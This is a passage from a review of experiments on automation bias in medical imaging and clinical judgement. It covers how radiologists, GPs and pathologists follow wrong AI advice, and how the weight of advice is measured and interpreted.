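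The conditional error probability, W, does not depend on whether readers behave reasonably. If the dermatologists in Küper's study had copied every suggestion, they would have been right far more often, but W would have risen from 56% to 100%. A hospital that tells its dermatologists to maximise their average accuracy may therefore, in effect, be telling them to stop catching the AI's errors.

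## False alarms and misses on chest radiographs and brain scans

A hospital that installs diagnostic AI decides whether to keep the results in the patient's record and whether the display points to a region of the image. Experimenters have varied both in chest X-ray experiments, and have also presented the same advice as coming from an AI or from a colleague. In two of the experiments below, radiologists also read the same images without AI, which gives the unaided error rate N that the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

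### Results on record and boxes on the image

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each image, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

The readers worked without AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read the result aloud. They believed that each of these three sessions used a different AI program, but one of the researchers had written all the results, and each image had the same result in all three. The results were wrong on 12 images, with "Abnormal" for eight patients without cancer and "Normal" for four with it.

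In one session the researchers said they would save the AI's results, and in another they said they would not. In the last session they again said they would save the results, and they drew a box around the suspicious region on every image labeled "Abnormal". They excluded one radiologist from the analysis because that radiologist suspected the study was about the readers' own behaviour. The table gives the other five radiologists' error rates on the 12 images and the lower bounds on the reversal rate r calculated from those rates.

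| Condition | Cancers missed | r, at least | Needless CT scans advised | r, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | – | 51.4% | – |
| Result saved | 33.0% | 31% | 86.0% | 71% |
| Result not saved | 26.7% | 25% | 80.5% | 60% |
| Result saved, with box | 20.7% | 18% | 80.5% | 60% |

The radiologists had found almost all of the missed cancers without AI, so difficult images can't explain the misses. The false alarms are harder to interpret because, even without AI, the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of the eight patients, and the confidence interval for that figure is wide (19% to 82%).

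The radiologists seem to have abandoned correct answers at least twice as often after a false alarm as after a false "Normal". One possible reason is that a needless CT scan does much less harm than a missed cancer, so a sensible radiologist needs less persuasion to order one. Another is that the images differed in difficulty. Nearly everyone could see the four cancers, but a radiologist who clears a patient whom half of her colleagues would scan is probably unsure. If difficulty is the main reason, r should be higher on images with a high N.

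Bernstein and colleagues say their study probably understates the effect because they planted errors on images that radiologists were likely to get right. This is true of the four cancers but not of the eight false alarms.

Saving the result had a small effect. When the radiologists thought nobody would save it, needless scans fell by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03) and misses fell by 6.3 (p = 0.13). With five readers and eight images, 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40. A simple test that counts changed answers would need at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05, so the reported 0.03 depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. The excluded radiologist also hadn't noticed that the two sets of instructions differed, so some of the others may not have thought much about the difference either.

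The effect could still be larger in a hospital, where a saved result may come up in court. In the brain-scan experiment described below, two radiologists said that legal risk would compel them to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Deleting the results would remove that pressure, but the hospital would lose the data it needs to measure how often its radiologists follow the AI's errors.

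The radiologists missed 20.7% of cancers in the session with boxes, compared with 33.0% without them (p = 0.04), a difference of two or three readings out of 20. The four images concerned had no box in either case, because the AI had called them "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort to spend searching the unmarked ones. This is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read each image three times and seen the same wrong results twice. Practice or growing doubt about AI could also explain the improvement.

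Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography experiment by Alberdi, which compared readers using computer-aided detection with a separate group working without it. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using the software found the cancer, compared with 46% of those without it. So r is at least 54%, and missing marks could mislead readers even with this older software.

### False aneurysms on brain scans

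An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Radiologists can look for aneurysms in the brain with MR angiography, a scan that shows blood vessels. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on 20 such scans. Commercial software produced all the suggestions, including the wrong ones. It had marked at least one harmless structure, usually a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm on ten scans, and had made only correct marks on the other ten.

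Each reader saw every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In each session a reader had AI for one set of scans and not for the other, so practice could not favour either condition, though it could have in the chest X-ray study. The researchers first showed the readers five correct AI findings to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

The readers rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and said whether the patient needed a follow-up examination. The table shows their answers for the ten false marks, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

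| Readers (three per group) | Rated 1, alone | Rated 1, with AI | Follow-up advised, alone | Follow-up advised, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 |

The inexperienced readers were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology. A rating that changes from 1 to 2 is still correct, since 2 means that an aneurysm is unlikely, so the advice on follow-up is a better measure of harm. For that advice, the inexperienced group's N is 33%, its W is 73%, and its r is at least 60%.

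All three groups gave nearly the same number of ratings of 1 when reading alone, so the residents weren't more doubtful about these arteries to begin with. But they may have had a different reason for their ratings. A neuroradiologist could have seen the loop and recognised it as harmless. The residents found only 69% of the real aneurysms without AI, so some may never have noticed the loop until the AI marked it. They would then have lacked the knowledge to dismiss the mark, which is a different weakness from deferring to the software.

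With AI, the same residents found every aneurysm. Whether this was worth the false alarms depends on how many patients have aneurysms. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% do, and that the software flags 91.2% of these patients and clears 83.5% of the others. On these assumptions, one in ten of its alarms would be real. Kim and colleagues put this share at about one in nine, but that is the ratio of real alarms to false ones. If the residents responded to the software in practice as they did in the study, they would find about 6 more aneurysms per 1,000 patients and advise about 65 more needless follow-ups.

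Kim and colleagues conclude that the very experienced readers were resilient to automation bias. These readers' total stayed at 19, which is weak evidence for this. Some of their ratings changed, but increases and decreases roughly cancelled out (p = 0.59). Even if none of the 19 ratings had changed and all were independent, a true reversal rate of up to about 15% would be compatible with the result. The ratings are not independent, because they come from only three people reading the same ten scans. If half of all neuroradiologists were easily misled, a random group of three would still include nobody who was one time in eight.

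The experiment also didn't test missed aneurysms. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might leave unmarked. An expert who readily dismisses a false mark could therefore still trust an unmarked scan. The experienced screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues, for example, missed many more of the cancers that the AI left unmarked when they used it than when they read without it.

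### The same advice from a colleague

Branch and colleagues attributed their misleading numbers only to a human radiologist. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared advice labeled as a radiologist's with the same advice labeled as an AI's. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a written diagnosis. For each participant, the diagnoses were wrong in two randomly chosen cases.

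About half of the doctors read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning system, and the rest read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on par with experts, but human experts had written all the advice.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label, but the label had no clear effect on their diagnoses. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who express scepticism about AI in a survey will catch its errors.

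The result does not rule out an effect of the label. For radiologists, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.4 times as high when the advice was labeled as human rather than AI, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.2. If the model was coded in the usual way, this estimate applies to the cases with wrong advice. An AI label could therefore make wrong advice somewhat more persuasive, or very slightly less.

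After wrong advice, the radiologists were wrong about 50% of the time and the other doctors 62%. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so it is unclear how many of these errors the advice caused. The scoring was also generous, because doctors who rejected the wrong diagnosis got credit even if they replaced it with another wrong one. On the other hand, the doctors were asked whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and agreeing may be easier than coming up with an alternative.

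Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they followed both pieces of wrong advice, and report that 28% of radiologists did so while another 28% rejected both. They conclude that susceptibility varies widely between individuals. But chance alone would produce nearly the same split. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each piece of wrong advice, about 35 of the 138 would follow both, 35 would reject both and 69 would follow one. The actual numbers were 38, 39 and 61. With only two pieces of wrong advice per person, the experiment can hardly show whether radiologists who followed both were more susceptible than the others or did so by chance. This may also be why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

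Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lung, where readers often miss them. Doctors who have overlooked an abnormality have little reason to reject a plausible but wrong suggestion.

### Pointing to a region of the image

A later experiment, with 220 physicians in the United States, used the same eight cases to compare two ways of explaining AI advice. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supported the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. Both groups first looked at the patient's X-ray without advice, but didn't have to record a diagnosis before the advice appeared. As before, the advice was wrong in two cases.

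When the advice was correct, physicians with the box gave the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with the example image. The box helped most with a broken rib, which 64% diagnosed correctly with it and 46% without it. When the advice was wrong, physicians gave the right diagnosis 23.6% of the time with the box and 26.1% with the example. This 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, but if the readings are treated as independent, the data are also compatible with the box lowering accuracy by about 10 points.

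Physicians were also quicker to agree with advice that came with a box, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers measured this with a score that combines agreement and speed, which they interpret as reliance without verification. Physicians can also agree quickly after checking, because the box shows them where to look. But their accuracy after wrong advice was no better with the box, so any checking it encouraged did not help them catch errors.

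About 75% of all diagnoses after wrong advice were wrong, compared with 56% in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Stricter scoring probably explains much of the gap, because physicians now had to give the correct diagnosis, whereas rejecting the wrong one had been enough in the earlier experiment.

These results seem to conflict with the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, according to AuntMinnieEurope. One reason may be that the mammography readers had either a heatmap or no explanation, while everyone in the chest X-ray experiment had some kind of explanation. If boxes and example images both prevented some errors, the chest X-ray experiment would not show it.

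The explanations also differed in how well they supported the AI's wrong suggestions. Radiologists had made up the boxes for the chest X-rays to support the stated diagnosis, even when it was wrong. The mammography heatmaps may have reflected the AI's original category and so given readers a clue to the right answer.

Session order is a third possible reason, since the mammography readers always had heatmaps last and Bernstein's radiologists always had boxes last. The chest X-ray experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning physicians to a box or an example image. Xu and colleagues also assigned their displays at random, and found that heatmaps did not help laypeople resist wrong predictions.

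Accuracy also fell when the AI's errors were natural and came with their own heatmaps. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, participants' accuracy on examinations that the AI got wrong fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after they saw the heatmap, and to 57.5% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. The heatmap was most harmful on examinations with an injury or disease. With students and qualified radiographers weighted equally, accuracy on these fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Many participants used a phone, on which a coloured overlay could easily hide a fine fracture, and no group saw the diagnosis without a heatmap. The results still show that a heatmap can mislead readers before the AI gives a diagnosis.

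The evidence suggests that the order of the sessions or the mismatch between heatmap and category explains the mammography result better than any general protective effect of heatmaps. A fair test would use an AI's natural errors and randomly assign readers to see its output with or without the heatmap. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a related experiment, compared X-rays with and without annotations, but all of its advice was correct, so it can't show what annotations do when the AI is wrong. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which covers 45 studies, reports that explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI but can also increase their trust in its wrong recommendations.

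The form of a written explanation also affects readers' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists used a language model's advice. They were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A differential diagnosis, which lists possible conditions, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

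## Weight of advice in judge-advisor experiments

A radiologist who moves from category 3 to category 4 after the AI suggests 5 has followed it partway, but a count of changed answers shows only that she changed. Psychologists who study advice measure how far people move. Their standard procedure, the judge-advisor system, comes from a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the "judge", estimates an unknown quantity, sees an estimate from an "advisor", and then gives a final estimate. The advisor can be another person, a group or an algorithm. AI-second reading follows the same order.

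Harvey and Fischer (1997) expressed the result as a ratio, the weight of advice. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

w = (F − I)/(A − I).

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the procedure with a question about the year the Suez Canal opened. A student first answers 1905 and then sees another student's estimate of 1830. If her final answer is 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 20/75, or 0.27. It would be 0 if she kept her first answer and 1 if she switched to 1830.

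The canal opened in 1869, so the adviser was off by 39 years and the student by 36. Moving partway toward the adviser's worse estimate still cut her error to 16 years, because one estimate was too early and the other too late. If she had moved halfway, to 1867 or 1868, she would have been off by no more than two years.

### When the ratio misleads

The ratio is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. If the two are close, small revisions to the estimate produce extreme values. A doctor who first estimates a patient's cancer risk at 3%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 4% and settles on 5% has a weight of 2, although she may only have preferred a round number.

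Most researchers drop the undefined cases and "clip" the rest, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) did both in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, an experiment on British general practitioners (GPs). They dropped 215 of the 3,140 responses because the GP's first estimate equalled the algorithm's, and they clipped 106. GPs moved away from the algorithm's estimate in only nine responses, so nearly all the clipped values must have come from GPs who went past it. Clipping therefore lowered the average weight slightly in this experiment, but it would raise the average if most of the extreme values were negative.

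Another version of the ratio, which Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists, always lies between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

This formula avoids clipping but loses the direction of the change. Suppose the first estimate is 10 and the advice is 20. A reader who moves away from the advice, to 0, scores 0.33, the same as one who moves a third of the way toward it. If the first estimate equals the advice, a reader who then changes her answer at all scores 0.5. The formula therefore counts every change as reliance on the AI. This is especially a problem when the two estimates come from sessions weeks apart, because people's answers vary even without advice.

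Researchers can avoid the division by using regression, as Rebholz and colleagues did in 2024. The definition of w can be rearranged to give

F = (1 − w)I + wA.

A regression of the final estimates on the first estimates and the advice gives an estimate of w from all the responses. If the two weights must add up to 1, the result is an average of the individual weights in which each counts in proportion to the square of the gap between I and A. A response with a gap of 40 points counts 100 times as much as one with a gap of 4, so responses with small gaps have little effect on the result. Rosbach and colleagues caution that regression makes it hard to separate the reader's influence from the adviser's when both have used the same information, because their estimates then rise and fall together.

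The measured weight of advice can depend a good deal on how it is calculated. The GPs' average weight was 0.54. On average, their first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the algorithm's, and they moved 10.2 points toward it, or 62% of the distance. In a simple regression, each extra point of distance was associated with 0.67 points of extra movement. The three figures probably differ because many GPs did not revise their estimates when the gap was small, which lowers an average that counts every response equally.

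The anchoring index that Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995 resembles the weight of advice but doesn't require a first estimate from each person. It is the difference between the median answers of a group that saw a high anchor and a group that saw a low one, divided by the difference between the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. Whether a weight is too high or too low depends on how much information the number carries. A weight of 0.36 might be too low for another person's estimate, but any positive weight is too high for a number from a wheel of fortune.

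### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose that a reader and her adviser are both unbiased, meaning that each is too high as often and by as much as too low, so that their errors average zero. Let p be the standard deviation of the reader's errors, q that of the adviser's, and k the correlation between them. If the reader gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of her final estimates is

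(1 − w)²p² + w²q² + 2w(1 − w)kpq.

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, we set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w)p² + 2wq² + 2(1 − 2w)kpq = 0.

Solving for w gives

w = (p² − kpq)/(p² + q² − 2kpq).

When the errors are independent, k is zero and the best weight is p²/(p² + q²). *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives this result. In its example, a judge whose error variance (the square of the standard deviation) is three times the adviser's should give the advice a weight of 75%. The table also gives the best weights for errors with a correlation of 0.5.

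| Error variances | Best weight, independent errors | Best weight, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's three times the adviser's | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adviser's three times the reader's | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Giving the advice a weight of one half is best when the reader and the advisor are equally accurate, whatever the correlation between their errors, as long as it is below 1. It is also sensible when the reader doesn't know which of them is more accurate. When one is more accurate, a positive correlation shifts the best weight further toward that one, because the less accurate estimate largely repeats the same errors and adds more of its own. If the correlation is higher than q/p, the best weight on the advice exceeds 1, so the reader's final estimate should lie beyond the advice, on the side away from their first estimate.

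A reader who ignores the correlation between her errors and the AI adviser's can do worse than one who copies the adviser. In the top row, with the adviser's variance set to 1, copying gives an average squared error of 1. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the adviser is 0.94, which lowers the error only to 0.99. A weight of 0.75, which would be best if the errors were independent, gives 1.07.

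None of these formulas sets the weight to zero when the advice is wrong, because the reader can't tell when that is. Suppose a second student correctly answered 1869 to the question about the canal, then saw the estimate of 1830 and gave it half the weight. Her revised answer would be almost 20 years off, even though the rule she followed reduces her errors on average. Giving positive weight to wrong advice is therefore not in itself a bias.

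### Why people rarely go halfway

In his first experiment, Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and showed them estimates drawn at random from those of 50 earlier participants. The students earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. Since the advisers were students like themselves, the best weight to give the advice was about one half on average. The students gave it a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

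Harvey and Fischer had found much the same when they asked participants to look at a map and estimate how many cattle in Britain had caught a virus. Participants mostly gave the advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Others cite overconfidence or anchoring on the first estimate.

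Judges who discount advice can still get most of its benefit. When the judge's and advisor's estimates are equally accurate and independent, averaging them cuts the average squared error by 50%. A constant weight of 0.27 on the advice cuts it by 39%, nearly four fifths of the possible gain.

But few people use a constant weight. Soll and Larrick (2009) ran four experiments and found that people chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of the cases, usually their own. They averaged the two in about a fifth of cases and used some other weight in the rest. An average weight of 0.27 could come from people who always move 27% of the way towards the advice, or from people who adopt it fully 27% of the time and otherwise ignore it. People who choose one estimate gain nothing if the two are equally accurate and they can't tell which is better. Two groups with the same average weight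 can therefore get very different benefits from the same advice.

Himmelstein (2022) found that the distribution of weights had three peaks, which correspond to declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. This pattern appeared both in his own data on forecasts and in Logg and colleagues' data on algorithmic advice.

Soll and Larrick compared choosing one estimate with averaging the two in a mathematical model and concluded that averaging usually does better unless one person is clearly and recognisably more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze calculated that, if the errors are independent, choosing the more accurate estimate is better than averaging once the other's error variance is more than three times as large. A reader who correctly judges her AI to be more accurate than she is by that margin would do better to copy it than to average, and better still to give it the best weight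 from the formula. But misjudging who is better does far more damage when choosing than when averaging, because a reader who chooses wrongly keeps none of the better estimate.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). It was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice, such as by calling the adviser an expert. Participants' age, gender and cultural individualism made no detectable difference.

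The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, not what to expect in a new experiment. Sampling error explained less than 1% of the variation between results. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply that the true averages under different conditions would mostly lie between about 0.07 and 0.71. For example, the weight was 0.16 in a sample that estimated life expectancy in different countries and 0.71 in one that involved a car purchase. The overall average may be a little too high, since the pattern of results suggests that some experiments with low weights were not published.

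People respond to an adviser's record when they can observe it. According to Pálfi and colleagues, participants in an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) who received feedback on their answers gave a good adviser a weight of 0.52 and a poor one 0.26. Even these weights can be too high for a very poor adviser or too low for one who is much better than the judge. In most experiments, however, participants only get a description of the adviser. Hospital staff are in a similar position when new software comes with a claim about its accuracy but they rarely find out whether it was right.

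### Clinicians and algorithms

Most of these participants were students or members of the public estimating things that mattered little to them. The review *Advice taking in medical decision making* (2026) calls egocentric discounting one of the most consistent findings of this research, but notes that more recent experiments have given experts problems from their own field.

The effect of professional experience varies. In a 2019 paper, Logg and colleagues reported weights of 0.35 to 0.45 for algorithmic advice on a series of visual estimates and forecasts. National security professionals in the same paper gave it weights of only 0.15 to 0.30. They discounted the algorithm even in business forecasting, which was not their field, so greater knowledge of the subject can't fully explain their resistance. They may have been more confident in their judgment in general.

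In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (2022), Bruun, White and colleagues studied 283 doctors, nurses and other staff who care for dying patients. These clinicians read five summaries of patients with advanced cancer, estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks, and revised the estimate after seeing advice. All the advice came from the same algorithm. Half of the clinicians knew this, and the other half believed it came from a colleague.

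In the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues, 157 GPs read 20 descriptions of invented patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer. They estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease, then saw the figure from QCancer, a risk calculator that British GPs can use in their software. GPs who wanted to keep their first estimate had to retype it, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort. The table lists the weights beside those from Logg and colleagues.

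| Participants | Source of advice, as described to them | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| National security professionals | Algorithm | 0.15–0.30 |
| Palliative-care clinicians | Colleague from another profession | 0.31 |
| Palliative-care clinicians | Algorithm | 0.44 |
| General practitioners | Algorithm | 0.54 |

The two figures for palliative care come from identical advice, so the label alone made a difference of about 0.12 or 0.13. Bruun and colleagues had told clinicians in the algorithm group that the algorithm was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse. The best weight for an equally accurate adviser is one half, whether or not the adviser and clinician share errors. By that standard, clinicians gave the algorithm nearly enough weight and their colleagues too little. In the group told that the advice came from a colleague, doctors believed it came from a nurse, and everyone else believed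 it came from a doctor. But status can't explain the whole difference, since nurses gave a weight of 0.32 to advice supposedly from a doctor and 0.46 to the algorithm's.

In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, the label had no clear effect on diagnoses. The two results are compatible, because a slight preference for one source can move a percentage by a few points but may not change a doctor's diagnosis. The palliative-care clinicians' years of experience also made little difference to the weights they gave. Those with at least 15 years in palliative care gave the algorithm a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for those with up to five.

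The GPs' mean weight of advice was 0.54, which Pálfi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the GPs considered the algorithm's estimates and their own almost equally valid. But only 12% of the individual weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs kept their first estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the algorithm's in 27%. They compromised in the other 44%, where the average weight must have been about 0.6 to produce the overall mean.

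The GPs' weight is high compared with those in most other experiments, but it may have been far too low for this task. Apart from background such as who accompanied the patient, the descriptions contained only factors that QCancer uses. The GPs also had to estimate the same quantity that the calculator does, the share of patients with the same risk factors and symptoms who have the cancer. A GP therefore knew nothing relevant that the calculator did not already use, and its figure came from the records of 2.5 million patients. In the formula, her errors were probably much larger than the calculator's, and the best weight was close to 1. In a real consultation, she can also see that a patient looks ill or notice that someone has entered a symptom incorrectly, so her own estimate adds information and the best weight is lower.

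Telling GPs more about the algorithm had little effect. Half of them had read about its origin and learned that it rated cancer patients as higher risk than other patients about 90% of the time. Pálfi and colleagues found that these GPs moved only 0.4 percentage points further towards the algorithm's estimate than the others (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9), after adjusting for the distance between the GP's first estimate and the algorithm's. The GPs without this information may already have assumed that a medical risk calculator was reliable.

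In a recent experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI's advice nearly as much weight as their own first estimates.

### Advice far from the first estimate

Experts would have some protection against an AI's worst errors if they gave advice less weight the further it was from their own judgment. In an earlier study of 15 GPs and actors posing as patients, experienced doctors said they ignored a cancer algorithm when it conflicted with their own opinion. Yaniv also found in later experiments that students gave less weight to advice that was far from their own opinions. He compares this to attitude change, where people start to find counterarguments or doubt the source when a message is very far from what they believe.

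The GPs in the larger experiment did not behave as such doctors say they do. They changed their estimates by more points when the algorithm's estimate was further from their first one. This increase slowed only slightly with distance. In the fitted curve, an extra point of distance added about 0.74 points of movement at a distance of 10 and 0.58 at a distance of 50. The curve would turn downward only at a distance of nearly 200 points, which is beyond the scale's maximum of 100.

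People can give distant advice less weight and still move further toward it. Someone who moves 4 points toward advice 10 points away, and 12 points toward advice 40 points away, has lowered her weight from 0.4 to 0.3 but moved three times as far. Pálfi and colleagues therefore analysed the movement itself. They also note an objection from *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* that earlier experiments had sorted advice into only two or three levels of distance, too few to show the shape of the relationship. In an experiment with distances between European capitals, which Himmelstein reanalysed, people discounted advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it.

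Whether a reader should give less weight to advice that is far from her own estimate depends on what kinds of errors the adviser makes. If her errors and the adviser's both follow a bell curve with a known spread, the best weight is the same at every distance. But suppose an algorithm is usually within 2 points of the truth and once in 50 cases gives an arbitrary number, perhaps because someone entered the wrong age. A reader who trusts her own estimate to within 10 points should then suspect the algorithm if the two differ by 40 points. If her own errors are often that large, she can infer much less from the gap about which of them is wrong.

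The experiment does not show how GPs would respond to such a failure, because the algorithm's figures were real and usually worth following. Many of the large gaps between the GPs' estimates and the algorithm's probably arose from the GPs' own errors. A test would need to plant errors of different sizes in the algorithm's figures, for patients whose risks GPs could estimate well.

GPs also changed their estimates less when they were more confident in their first one, as measured by the narrowest range they were almost certain contained the true figure. Confidence may not be the cause, because the analysis did not control for how far the first estimate was from the calculator's. A GP who starts with a high estimate probably gives a wider range and is also further from the calculator's figure, which was typically about 4%. She then has more room to move, even if her confidence doesn't affect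 how much weight she gives the calculator.

### Neglect of shared information

In the 2023 working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists for the probabilities of possible findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's probabilities did not consistently do so. Compared with an ideal reader who combined all the information correctly, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, which came partly from the same X-ray.

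Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI flags pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she treats the AI's result as independent confirmation, she counts the shadow twice and becomes too confident. Giving the AI more weight would not by itself correct this mistake. She would also need to know which of the AI's errors she is likely to share, which she can't learn from a probability on the screen.

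Like these radiologists, Küper's dermatologists relied on the AI too little on average, but they still changed some right answers to the AI's wrong ones. The same could be true of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the information better, it is usually best to assign each case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI support. That could improve average accuracy, but no radiologist would check the cases assigned to the AI.

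## From weight of advice to wrong decisions

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because each genetic test needs a certain amount of tumor DNA to work reliably. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25% tumor cells. If a pathologist estimates 35% when the true figure is 15%, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation for lack of tumor DNA. An estimate of 60% when the true figure is 80% is also off by 20 percentage points, but both figures are above the minimum.

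The weight of advice measures how far an AI's figure moves such estimates, but not how many of them end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. Rosbach and colleagues measured both in the same people.

### What the pathologists did with the AI's figure

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images without AI help, then again two weeks later with the AI's percentage on the screen. They could also switch on coloured dots that marked every cell the AI had counted, which gave them some means of checking its percentage.

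For half of the images in each session, the page showed a ten-second countdown at the top, about as long as the fastest pilot tester had needed per image. The page blurred the image after 7.5 seconds but still accepted answers after the countdown ended, so the countdown was more a source of stress than a strict limit.

With the AI, the participants' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Rosbach and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much weight participants gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's figure when making their final estimates.

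| Readings | Weight on first estimate | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI nearer the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Sensible use of advice would also produce the positive weight on the AI that Rosbach and colleagues treat as evidence of anchoring. The AI was nearer the truth than the participant in 297 readings and further away in 234, so the two were about equally accurate. When a judge and an adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is one half.

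They also conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring. However, the countdown raised the participants' average error when they worked alone, from 13.6 to 15.3 points, and people should rely more on advice when their own estimates get worse. If the participants' errors were independent of the AI's and 0.41 was the best weight without the countdown, the best weight with it would be about 0.47, close to the measured 0.48.

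More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with the ratio that always lies between 0 and 1, and it fell by 0.06 with each step up in their four categories of experience. That adds up to a difference of 0.18 between participants with less than five years of experience and those with more than 15, although only two participants had less than five. People who are less consistent between sessions can also score higher on this ratio without following the AI more.

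Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with a ratio 0.03 lower if participants reported it in the session without the AI, and 0.08 higher if they reported it in the session with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may rely on it more. But participants rated their confidence after entering their estimate, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to agree.

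### Estimates that would have changed anyway

Some estimates would have changed between the sessions even without the AI, and part of that change would look like advice-taking. A participant and the AI both estimate the same percentage, so when she corrects an earlier error, her new estimate will often be closer to the AI's as well.

This effect could be large. Suppose the true percentages vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 15, and a reader's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and are independent from one reading to the next. If she reads every image twice and never sees the AI's estimates, a regression of her second estimates on her first and the AI's will still give the AI a weight of 0.28. These standard deviations are invented, and real readers repeat some of their errors, which would lower that weight. Still,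 the measured weight of 0.44 probably overstates how much the AI moved the pathologists' estimates.

The last two rows of the table are even harder to interpret, because the split between them depends on the error of the first estimate, which is partly luck. The rows seem to show that the pathologists could tell good advice from bad. This is possible, since they could have seen from the dots that the AI had miscounted.

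A pathologist's estimates for one image might scatter around the true value of 40%, while the AI's estimate is 44%. If she first says 28%, the AI is closer to the truth than she is. Two weeks later, her estimate would average about 40% with or without the AI, so she would seem to have moved 12 of the 16 points toward the AI's estimate, a weight of advice of 0.75. If she first says 42%, the AI is further from the truth than she is, and a second estimate of 40% looks like a move away from the AI's. The AI can therefore appear more persuasive when it is closer to the truth than she is, even if she never looks at its estimate.

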